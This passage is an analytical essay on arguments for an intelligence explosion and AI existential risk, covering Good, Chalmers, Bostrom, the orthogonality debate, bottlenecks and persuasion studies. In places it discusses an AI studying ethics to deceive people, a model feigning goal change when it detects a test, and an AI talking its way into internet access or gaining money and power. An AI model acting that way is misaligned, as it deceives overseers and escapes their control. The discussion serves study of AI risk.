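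An acceleration across the industry doesn't mean that one company wins, either. Hanson pointed out that feedback gives a project no advantage over its rivals if it works about as well for them. To break away, a company would need a feedback loop much stronger than the one outside it, and outsiders can't easily measure that difference. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing power, and what share of their technical advances comes from AI.

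## Arguments that use the word in more than one sense

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for self-sustaining progress that does not mention intelligence, but older arguments for an intelligence explosion do use the word. Critics say that some of these arguments equivocate, meaning that the word has one meaning in one premise and a different meaning in the next. Suppose a chess club admits every strong player, and somebody argues that it has to admit Mike Tyson because he is strong. Both premises may be true, but "strong" refers to chess skill in the first and physical strength in the second, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

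A defender can repair an argument that equivocates by using the word in one sense throughout, provided every premise is still true in that sense.

### Good's argument, step by step

I. J. Good put his argument for an intelligence explosion into a few lines of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
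2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.
5. That machine can design one that is more intelligent again, and so on.
6. So machine intelligence will explode and leave human intelligence far behind.

In the first three steps, intelligence means a list of abilities. The machine beats everyone at all of them, including design. These steps don't require averaging the abilities or assuming that they share a cause.

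Step 4 needs a further argument, which the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *The Singularity* (2010). If people designed the machine, and it can design better machines than people can, then it can design a better machine than itself. (If other machines helped them, it would have to outdo the people and those machines working together.) But "more intelligent" now compares two machines that both far surpass people at everything, and Good's definition gives no way to rank them. Where the argument fails depends on how we rank them.

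| What "more intelligent" means in steps 4 and 5 | Where the argument breaks |
|---|---|
| It has a higher average over many tasks | Step 5, because an average can rise without any gain in design |
| It has more of one capacity that lies behind all abilities | No step breaks because of the wording |
| It learns new tasks from less experience | Step 5, unless it also gets the experience it needs to learn design |
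| It reaches more of its goals | Step 5, if it owes its success to something other than skill at design |
| It is better at designing machines | Step 6, which promises gains in everything else too |

Suppose the best human designer scores 100 at design and the best human chemist scores 100 at chemistry. The ultraintelligent machine scores 150 at both, and the best successor it can build scores 250 at chemistry and 150 at design. The successor's average is 200, so it is more intelligent in that sense, but the series ends there because the successor can't design anything its maker couldn't.

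Good's argument uses "intelligence" in the same sense throughout only on the causal reading, in which one capacity lies behind every ability. Good doesn't argue for that reading in his few lines. Even if it is correct, the gains may shrink with each generation. Chalmers imagines a 10 percent increase in intelligence that yields only a 5 percent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Intelligence would then never rise more than about 21 percent above its starting point.

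### Three conceptions in Bostrom's book

Bostrom built on Good's argument in his 2014 book, *Superintelligence*. In *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum finds three conceptions of intelligence in the book. The first is the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do. The second is a single quantity that measures how effective a mind is. The third is planning skill, which covers prediction and finding the means to an end. The critic then judges how likely four of Bostrom's outcomes would be under each conception.

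| Outcome | All-round ability | Single quantity | Planning skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fast explosion | Highly unlikely | Likely | Unclear |
| All of the "superpowers" | Highly likely | Highly unlikely | Highly unlikely |
| Absurd goals | Highly unlikely | Unclear | Likely |
| Goals that never change | Unlikely | Unclear | Likely |

The superpowers are six abilities that Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would soon have, including hacking, social manipulation and technology research. No column in the critic's table lists all four outcomes as likely, and the critic thinks this defeats Bostrom's case. The critic also admits that the entries are vague and subjective.

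Bostrom's text supports the critic on all-round ability, although his definition is stronger than the critic's summary. A superintelligence must greatly exceed people in virtually all domains, not just match them. The superpowers then follow almost by definition, and the hard part is showing that anyone will build such a system.

The book also treats intelligence as a single quantity, but less depends on this than the critic suggests. Bostrom writes equations for the growth of intelligence, and in one of them it becomes infinite after 18 months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) points out that he offers these equations "for illustration only" and that he expects the assumption behind the 18 months to fail near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner. Bostrom also writes that if we learned that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do,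 because it might have special tricks for test questions and not much else. He therefore probably doesn't believe in a single scale of intelligence.

When Bostrom defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, he uses "intelligence" to mean planning skill. He had already explained in a 2012 paper that the word there roughly meant the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to reach a goal. So he uses the word in several senses, but he tells readers about at least this one.

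The critic argues that a fast intelligence explosion requires intelligence to be a single quantity, because exponential growth needs a variable that grows in proportion to itself, and a mix of different abilities contains no such variable. A commenter on the essay called this a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

A simple example supports the commenter's point. Suppose a system has two abilities, programming and planning experiments, and each month the score for each rises by a fifth of the other's current score. If the scores start at 100 and 50, they rise to 110 and 70 after one month, 124 and 92 after two, and about 142 and 117 after three. Their sum grows by 20 percent a month, and each score soon grows at nearly that rate, even though no single ability drives the growth. The numbers are invented, and real abilities may help each other much less.

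Bostrom could therefore use "intelligence" to mean all-round ability in arguing for both the explosion and the superpowers. The remaining dispute is about goals. The critic finds it "extraordinarily unlikely" that a system could ponder moral dilemmas, interpret poetry and examine its own desires with great skill, and still want only to fill the universe with paperclips. The commenter replied that some people have had a deep grasp of literature, a talent for moral philosophy and great social skills along with terrible aims. This disagreement is about how minds work, so choosing a single definition of intelligence would not settle it.

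### Does the danger need two kinds of intelligence?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, turn the problem about goals into a formal charge of equivocation. They reconstruct the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
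3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, meaning human mental abilities and more of them. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach whatever goal one has. Even if general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, the argument fails, because the premise about goals would hold only for the instrumental part.

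Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using general intelligence in both premises. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that winning isn't the point and let the child win. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could conclude that there are better things to do. If people can reflect on their goals and change them, a system with much greater general intelligence should be able to as well. The claim that its intelligence can go with any goal then needs new support.

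Müller and Cannon next try instrumental intelligence in both. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, plays chess and Go far better than any person but is not dangerous, because it considers only the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things beyond the board, such as its electricity supply or its opponent's weaknesses. They see no reason why a program that could do this would never consider whether winning matters. They imagine a much improved Go program, which people who warn of the danger expect to realise "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

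They conclude that there is no sound argument yet for existential risk from superintelligent AI. They add that a highly capable instrumental system could still do great damage if people design or use it badly. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for the whole argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he starts his reply by granting that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal. It is unclear how often it would do so, but he expects that reflection would rarely change the goal.

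Suppose a machine's goal is to maximize the number of paperclips, and it considers adopting the goal of protecting ecosystems instead. It needs some standard for comparing the two goals. Its goal is still paperclips while it decides, so it chooses the option that will lead to more of them. That usually means keeping its current goal. Writers on AI call this tendency goal integrity.

Häggström allows for exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI captures the machine and threatens to smash it and destroy every paperclip the AI can find. The AI offers instead to make and look after 10^17 paperclips if the machine changes its goal to protecting ecosystems. The machine would then change its goal, because doing so would produce more paperclips.

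He also explains why the Go program might never accept that killing everyone is bad. It can consider the thought as well as any person can. But if "bad" means "leading to fewer wins at Go", the thought is false, and greater intelligence makes a system less likely to believe false things. Being unable to believe it is no more a limit on the program's intelligence than being unable to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

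This explanation fails if "bad" has a meaning that doesn't depend on the program's goal. Häggström therefore sets out three conditions that must hold for intelligence alone to make a machine good: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts that all three conditions hold but doesn't rule it out.

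Even the Tall Order might not save us, because morality might truly require maximising pleasure, a possibility Bostrom considers. A machine that acted on that morality might turn all available matter, including human brains, into whatever arrangement feels the most pleasure per kilogram.

### Who is right about goals?

Müller and Cannon ask where the program's thoughts would stop. The program looks beyond the board only for facts that affect its chances of winning. These include the possibility of being switched off, but not the fact that other things matter more than winning. The program may even study ethics closely, because understanding what people consider fair will make it better at deceiving them. As MIRI remarks about a similar argument, people can understand a stranger's motives without acquiring them. The ability to reason about ethics may be part of general intelligence, but it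 is distinct from being motivated by that reasoning.

But Häggström's answer works best for a machine that has one fixed final goal and knows what it is. He admits that his defence is partly circular because it assumes that such stable goals are possible. He also thinks it is debatable whether people have final goals at all. A trained AI system might, like us, have several loose aims that conflict in unusual situations. It would then have no single standard for rejecting a new goal, and reflection might change its aims for better or worse.

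We can remove the equivocation by rewriting the argument without the word "intelligence":

1. People may build a system that gets its way in most matters even when they resist.
2. That system may have a goal whose pursuit would kill people, and its abilities may not lead it to give the goal up.
3. So people may build a system that kills them.

This argument is valid, so Müller and Cannon's objection doesn't show that the danger is unreal. How much danger there is depends on how likely each "may" in the premises is. If the system in the first premise has a 30 percent chance of existing, and a system like that has a 10 percent chance of having and keeping such a goal, the risk is 3 percent.

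Häggström puts the risk over the next hundred years at around 10 percent, but the orthogonality thesis can't provide that figure, and he gives his reasons for it in a separate book. He argues that the risk is above zero unless the Tall Order is certain, but that would be true even if the risk were one in a billion. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the thesis as a theoretical possibility and then using it in a way that exaggerates the chance of hostile AI.

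### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Chalmers first states Good's argument with a scale of intelligence. He defines superintelligence as being at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse, which assumes that mice, people and machines all have a place on the scale. He then gives a version for readers who reject the scale. It has three premises:

1. Some capacity G amplifies itself. Whenever G increases, the ability to create systems with G increases at least in proportion.
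2. We can create systems with more G than we have.
3. Large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H, a capacity we care about.

If all three are true, G will explode and H will rise with it, unless something prevents systems from using their abilities. Chalmers calls these obstacles defeaters, and they include disasters, lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. In his example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

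All three premises are empirical, and only the step from them to the conclusion depends on logic. The premise that we can create systems with more G is the easiest to check, because researchers can give people and machines the same programming work.

Self-amplification is much harder to check, partly because "in proportion" depends on the units. Suppose each generation of machines scores 100 points more than the last, going from 100 to 200, 300 and 400. On a scale that counts doublings, the same gains are 1, 0.58 and 0.42, so steady progress appears to slow. Chalmers points out this problem for measures of intelligence and restricts his argument to measures that match our intuitions. A more definite unit would help, such as the number of days a system needs for a fixed piece of research.

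The correlations Chalmers often refers to are not enough to support the premise about H, because skills can also rise together when companies train each new model on more of everything. Someone has to raise G alone and see whether H rises too.

H may also follow very slowly. Suppose persuasion rises by one point each time programming ability doubles, and programming ability doubles every year. After ten years, programming ability is 1,024 times as high and persuasion is only ten points higher. Both keep rising without limit, as they should if the argument is right, but nobody would call the change in persuasion an explosion.

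Chalmers weakens the argument's requirements in two ways. The link between G and H has to exist only in one type of system that we can build, not in all possible systems. G also doesn't have to make a system better at H itself, as long as it makes the system better at creating others with H. For example, a designer that is never happy might still design happy machines. He says that whether the link exists is still a substantive question for each capacity, and he finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

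Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind a self-amplifying intelligence explosion lack adequate support, and that the defences by Chalmers and Bostrom don't overcome the case for scepticism.

### Returns on reinvested thought

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) is mainly about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further a system improves when it uses its improved thinking to improve itself again. For example, a system might write a faster version of its own program and use the time saved to look for the next improvement.

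He illustrates the question with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The number k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is 0.99, a hundred neutrons become 99, then 98, and eventually none, but if k is 1.01, they become more than two million after a thousand rounds.

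The length of a round matters as much as k. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes, which was slow enough to control. They doubled that slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons appear only after a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, a reactor with the same k would have doubled its neutrons every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement is like Fermi's reactor, while one that only has to rewrite its software could be more like the reactor without the delay.

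Yudkowsky describes three possibilities and gives an argument for each. In an intelligence fizzle, k is below one, because on many problems a small gain in performance takes a huge increase in computing power. Suppose a million units of work bring an improvement equal to the logarithm of a million, which is 6. If the system reinvests those 6 units, for a total of 1,000,006, its improvement rises to only 6.000003.

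In an intelligence combustion, k is slightly above one. The world economy has grown at a roughly steady percentage rate for decades, even though many clever people reinvest what they discover. On this view, which Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson, machines would gradually speed up growth, and each AI would contribute only a small part of it.

In an intelligence explosion, k is well above one even for the quick improvements. Yudkowsky points out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use science to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make itself larger and faster.

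None of these arguments settles how large k is. The argument for a fizzle depends on what counts as a small gain. A chess program needs several times the computing power to look one move further ahead, but that move may decide the game. Economic history shows what happens when people reinvest discoveries without redesigning their brains. Evolution did redesign brains, but those brains took no part in the designing. The dispute is about minds that use their discoveries to redesign themselves, and neither history is an example of this.

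Yudkowsky proposes that each side write down its growth curve and state which past observations would contradict it. This would be progress even if nobody could calculate k, because a theory that fits every possible history can't predict the future. Cunningham and colleagues later attempted something similar with rough estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

### Davis and MIRI on intelligence and power

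Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, raised a different objection in his review of Bostrom's book. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes on the book's chapter about superpowers, quotes his complaint that Bostrom treats a big rise in intelligence as if it had to bring an equally big rise in power. According to MIRI's summary, Davis points out that elephants have larger brains than mice but aren't superintelligent by comparison, and that being faster gives squirrels no decisive advantage over turtles.

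MIRI answers that Bostrom doesn't make so strong a claim, and that the claim becomes trivial if "intelligence" names a kind of power. But MIRI then suggests using the word this way, for power that doesn't depend on physical strength or the details of the environment. Anyone who does so can't give a system's intelligence as a reason to expect it to be powerful, and has to show that it has the power.

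The rest of the reply is stronger because it hardly relies on the word. MIRI prefers Chalmers's version, which uses programming ability, and asks five questions. Will the first superintelligence come from systems that improve themselves? How much of the improvement will come from a skill that helps improve itself, such as programming? Will the gains lead to further gains, or will they keep stalling? Will the skills people worry about, such as strategy and manipulation, improve as well or lag far behind? How long will this take?

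A few skills would be enough to make an AI a concern, even if it were hopeless at others. Bostrom expects a self-improving AI to prioritize electrical engineering over impressionist painting, because engineering helps with far more goals. MIRI sees no obvious reason to expect that a single number would describe an AI as well as g describes people, and it adds that even g doesn't predict a person's individual skills in detail.

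MIRI's answer about the animals also concerns something definite, speed. A scientist who thought a million times as fast as a person would do about 115 years of thinking in an hour and 2,700 years in a day. We can learn little about an advantage of that size from the gap between squirrels and turtles. The argument needs evidence that an AI could do a scientist's thinking at such a speed, but Bostrom's comparison of transistors with neurons shows only that physics would allow it. MIRI concedes that a scientist who needed a particle accelerator would still have to wait for someone to build it.

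MIRI nevertheless defends imprecise words. It imagines a Sumerian merchant, 5,000 years ago, who predicts that writing will make "society's knowledge level" rise faster and faster. The phrase is too vague for exact forecasts, but he is right about the direction of change and knows more than neighbours who expect none. This is a fair defence of rough predictions, but MIRI chose the example knowing how history turned out, and a merchant with an equally vague theory about the stars would have been just as confident.

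### What each argument needs without the word

Versions of all these arguments survive without the word "intelligence", but each makes a narrower claim and needs evidence of its own.

| Argument | The claim without the word | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Good | AI systems that design AI better than people do will build even better designers | Successive models that work alone on the same research problems with equal computing power, and gains that don't shrink |
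| Chalmers | Gains in a self-amplifying skill also produce gains in other skills | Models with extra training in that skill only, compared with otherwise identical ones |
| Yudkowsky | Each improvement pays for a larger one, and soon | Measured returns on research, and the time each round takes |
| Müller and Cannon's target | A system that people can't stop may keep a deadly goal | Contests against people who resist, and tests of whether more capable systems drop harmful goals |
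| MIRI | A few very strong skills are enough to be dangerous | Tests of those skills, whatever the overall score |

The test of goals would also help to decide between Müller and Cannon and Häggström. Researchers could train models of increasing ability to pursue the same strange but harmless goal, then give them good reasons to abandon it. The results would favour Müller and Cannon if the more capable models gave up the goal more often, and Häggström if they gave it up equally often or less often. A model that recognised the test might only pretend to give up the goal, so the researchers would also have to watch what it did when it seemed to be unobserved.

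Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Suppose a laboratory found that each generation of its models sped up AI research more than the last. Good's argument would look much stronger, but the laboratory would still not know whether the models were becoming better at manipulating people or what they would do with the skill. Saying only that AI is "becoming more intelligent" would hide that two of the three questions were still open.

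## From solving problems to getting results in the world

Bostrom defined superintelligence by how well a system does mental work. Results in the world also depend on time, money, materials, facts that nobody has measured yet and the cooperation of other people. Many people go further than Bostrom's definition when they assume that a system far better than us at mental tasks could achieve almost anything, from curing cancer within weeks to taking over a country.

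In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, suggests that people talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence" as economists do about other inputs. For example, an air force needs both planes and pilots. Once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots doesn't help much, so the marginal returns to pilots are low. Amodei wants people to ask the same about intelligence, "how much does being smarter help with this task, and on what timescale?"

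### A game, the weather and a drug trial

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw. A bright child can learn to play perfectly in an afternoon, and after that no opponent, however intelligent, can beat her. More intelligence helps a player only if she or her opponent still makes mistakes, because the rules allow nothing better than a draw against perfect play. A clever machine could still try to win by offering the child sweets to lose, but its success would then depend on its skill with children rather than its skill at the game.

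Chollet suspects that intelligence itself has a ceiling like this. In posts quoted in Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's newsletter, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work barely improves it.

Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in a particular town on a particular afternoon four months from now. The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences now grow into large ones later. Suppose an error in today's measurements doubles every two days. A forecaster whose measurements were a thousand times more accurate would gain about ten doublings, or 20 days. Gaining another 20 days would take another thousandfold improvement. A more intelligent system might design better instruments, but it can't work out details that nobody measured. Amodei accepts this limit and expects even an incredibly powerful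 AI to see only marginally further ahead in chaotic systems than today's computers. Some long-range predictions are still easy, such as that July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January. A farmer can also build a reservoir and have less need to know which days will be dry.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years. They need one year to develop the drug and plan the trial, and five years to run it. If an AI did all the thinking instantly, they would have their answer after five years instead of six, because they would still have to follow the patients for five years.

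However, better thinking can reduce the number of trials. If each trial takes five years and one candidate drug in ten works, researchers who test the drugs one after another will need ten trials on average, or 50 years. If a better understanding of the disease improved the odds to one in two, they would need two trials on average, or ten years. They could save even more time if they found a change in the blood that showed within six months whether a drug was working, but they would first need some long trials to find out whether the blood test was reliable.

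### Persuading a stranger

Even a good argument can fail to change a stranger's mind, and for a long time nobody knew how AI systems compared with professional persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing them, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then exchanged messages with a human or an AI persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

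The human persuaders were skilled and had reason to try hard. The 87 selected laypeople were the best of 1,154 entrants in an online persuasion tournament. The 19 professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

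| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

(The last lead compares the coached debaters with the AI in their own experiment. The others use the AI's average over all three.)

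43 of the debaters came back for the coaching. They spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and only matched the coached debaters. It normally wrote 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, and false claims worked about as well as true ones.

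Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from knowing many facts, or things that sound like facts, and typing them quickly, rather than from superior intelligence. A website could therefore reduce that advantage by limiting the length and speed of messages, which might be much easier than making the model less capable.

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity over seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

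More ability does help here, but there are other limits. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fourth experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation. The participants were also paid volunteers who had agreed to chat, whereas a campaign has to find people who will read its messages for a quarter of an hour. Many people will also trust a friend more than a stranger who writes well. The guard who controls an AI's internet connection has more at stake than a pound, so nobody can calculate from these results how often he would give in.

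### How much time can faster thinking save?

Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 20 spent thinking and 80 spent waiting for deliveries, tests and replies. If the thinking took no time, the project would still take 80 days, so it would be only 1.25 times as fast. If thinking had originally taken 80 of the 100 days, eliminating that time would make the project five times as fast.

In general, if thinking takes up a fraction x of the time and becomes k times as fast, the whole project becomes

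1 / (1 − x + x/k)

times as fast. However large k is, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − x).

| Share of the time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.82 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.57 | 5 |
| 99% | 9.17 | 100 |

In the first row, thinking ten times as fast brings nearly all the possible gain. A machine that thinks a million times as fast as a person would hardly improve on one that thinks ten times as fast, unless nearly all the work is thinking.

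The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes spending in the calculation. In one of his examples, machines of all kinds account for a third of a research budget. If they became infinitely good at what they do, research would become 2.25 times as fast.

We can get the same figure in two steps. In this example, the machines' tasks take up a third of the time as well as a third of the money. If those tasks took no time, the whole job would take two-thirds as long, making it 1.5 times as fast. If they also cost nothing, the laboratory could spend 1.5 times as much on the remaining tasks, which would speed them up by another factor of 1.5. Multiplying the two speedups gives 2.25.

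But many research machines are microscopes, telescopes and particle accelerators, which don't improve just because a computer becomes cleverer. If AI does only half of the machines' work, five-sixths of the project remains, and the speed-up falls to 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

AI can make a much bigger difference by taking over work that people do now. If it were infinitely good at its tasks and took over a quarter of the human tasks as well as all the machines' tasks, half of the original project would remain for people, and research would be four times as fast. If it took over 90 percent of the human tasks instead, only a fifteenth would remain, and research would be 225 times as fast. To make research ten times as fast, it would have to take over about half of the human tasks, however good it was at the tasks it already had. How many tasks a system can do therefore matters at least as much as how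 well it does them.

Jones expects the answer to differ between fields. A superintelligence could enormously speed up pure mathematics or software design, because nearly all the work is thinking, but perhaps only modestly speed up particle physics or drug development.

### More code, but few more finished programs

Software should therefore be one of the best cases for AI. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tests how far the gains extend, using data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026. It compares developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week one year earlier.

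Developers who used all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work on their own, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before and made 180 percent more commits (recorded sets of changes to a program). But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more finished versions.

The formula shows how this can happen. If writing code took up about a quarter of the work behind a release and became 17.3 times as fast, releases would become 1.3 times as frequent. With that share of the work, even instant coding would raise releases by only 32 percent. The calculation is rough because a longer program isn't necessarily more useful and the newer tools also help with later stages. But it fits Demirer and colleagues' explanation that people still have to review the code, put it together and decide when it is ready.

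Reviewing code is mental work too, so the limit here is still thinking. People do part of that thinking, and the machine has to wait for them. They may have good reason to keep reviewing the code themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) mentions a physicist who found an invalid calculation in an AI coding agent's work, even though the program had passed its numerical tests.

Demirer and colleagues also estimate how well extra output from AI can make up for limited human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero when one input can't replace the other. They estimate 0.25 for software, while Jones's example assumes 0.5. If the elasticity for research were as low as it is for software, Jones's infinitely good machines would make research about 1.7 times as fast, instead of 2.25 times.

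The number of new apps rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly in Google's Play Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, judging by ratings or downloads, didn't rise in any of the four. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether customers need longer to find them. These explanations lead to different forecasts, because better models could make better apps but can't easily give people more time to use them.

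The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which may have gained more. The tools also weren't assigned to developers at random, so people may have adopted them just as they were about to take on more work. The researchers checked for this in several ways, including a comparison with coding tools that don't use AI.

### Ways round a bottleneck

Amodei lists five kinds of limit on what intelligence can do. Cells, animals and people respond at their own speed. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where researchers have many theories but too few results from accelerators to choose between them. Some systems are chaotic. Laws and habits restrict what people can or will do. The last limit is the laws of physics.

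In Amodei's view, only the last kind is absolute. He expects intelligence to run into many limits at first and then gradually find ways around them. An AI could help build the bigger accelerator, devise an experiment on cells in a dish to replace a slow one on animals, or work out how to run clinical trials with less bureaucracy.

He thinks that with many more talented researchers, the most important discoveries in biology could come at least ten times as fast. One reason he gives is that many of these discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. Another reason is that the same few researchers often make several such discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. These are good reasons to think that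 ideas have been scarce, though it is easier to see in hindsight that CRISPR was the oddity worth studying.

A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of Amodei's essay, thinks even Amodei is too sure that the bottlenecks he describes will hold. The commenter asks how anyone can be confident that they can't be sped up or avoided, when AI could put far more intellectual labour into a problem than our whole civilization has put into any topic so far.

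An AI system would also have options that a single scientist lacks. It could run as thousands of copies, earn money to pay for laboratories and staff, and even increase the supply of computing power it runs on. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* describes one feedback loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which AI and robots build more of them. It adds that both would eventually level off, and that regulation or diminishing returns could slow them long before they reached any physical limit.

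The bottleneck formula can't refute this view, because it takes the share of time spent thinking as given. If a better plan makes half the experiments unnecessary in the project with 20 days of thinking and 80 of waiting, only 40 days of waiting remain. With instant thinking, the project is then 2.5 times as fast, twice the supposed maximum. People who cite the formula against AI have to show that the waiting is necessary.

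On the other hand, ways around a bottleneck usually have bottlenecks of their own. A new particle accelerator, for example, needs a tunnel, which someone has to dig. A thousand copies of an AI can plan a thousand clinical trials at once, but each trial needs its own patients, and no trial will finish sooner.

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, treat the disagreement as one about whether intelligence can substitute for physical capacity. Suppose a company has 100 units of each and produces 100 units of output. If the two complement each other, with output equal to their harmonic mean, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 182, and no amount can raise it above 200. If they can replace each other, with output equal to their ordinary average, ten times as much intelligence raises output to 550, and adding more can raise it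 without limit.

Kording and Marinescu think complements are the more realistic assumption for now. Better teaching materials still need a teacher and a classroom, and they know of no recipe that dramatically increases the pleasure of eating. But a video call can replace a flight, and nobody knows how many other physical tasks an AI might find a way to replace.

### Intelligence and power

When someone asked the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel what intelligence was, he said it was the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) concedes that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

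His answer was close to Legg and Hutter's definition, but theirs doesn't have this consequence because it averages an agent's performance over many environments, and an agent's position is part of its environment. To compare Stalin with a librarian, we would have to put both in the same situations, including many in which neither controlled a secret police. The mistake is to judge ability by what people achieve from very different starting points.

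Patel argues that the power of presidents and party leaders comes mostly from authority and trust, which get many people to work with them. Strategy games such as Go and Diplomacy are misleading because they isolate a kind of reasoning that matters much less in politics. He also distinguishes individuals from societies. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many people like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects companies run by AI to outcompete everyone else through ordinary commerce, rather than one AI to outthink the whole world.

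Some of his readers objected. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president, and pointed out that a trait can matter a great deal even if the most powerful people don't have the most of it. Another replied that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and share what it remembers.

Copying a mind helps with some routes to power more than others. A thousand copies of a good programmer could do a thousand programming jobs, and their owner could spend the income on lawyers, advertising or more computers. Copying a president's mind a thousand times would not create any more presidencies. An AI system with no public office and no reputation might therefore gain money long before it gained authority.

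The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 for considering AI's power instead of its intelligence. One advantage is that people can often control an AI's power even when they can't control its skill. A bank decides whether an AI can make payments, and a laboratory decides whether it can order chemicals. But power and skill are hard to separate completely, because a persuasive system may be able to talk people into giving it access.

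### Why daily life has changed so little

Noahpinion says that AGI, or even superintelligence, "is certainly here". AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, and most people use AI every day. Yet people still commute, sit in front of a computer and collect a paycheck. AI hasn't significantly disrupted employment, and productivity has grown fairly well but not spectacularly.

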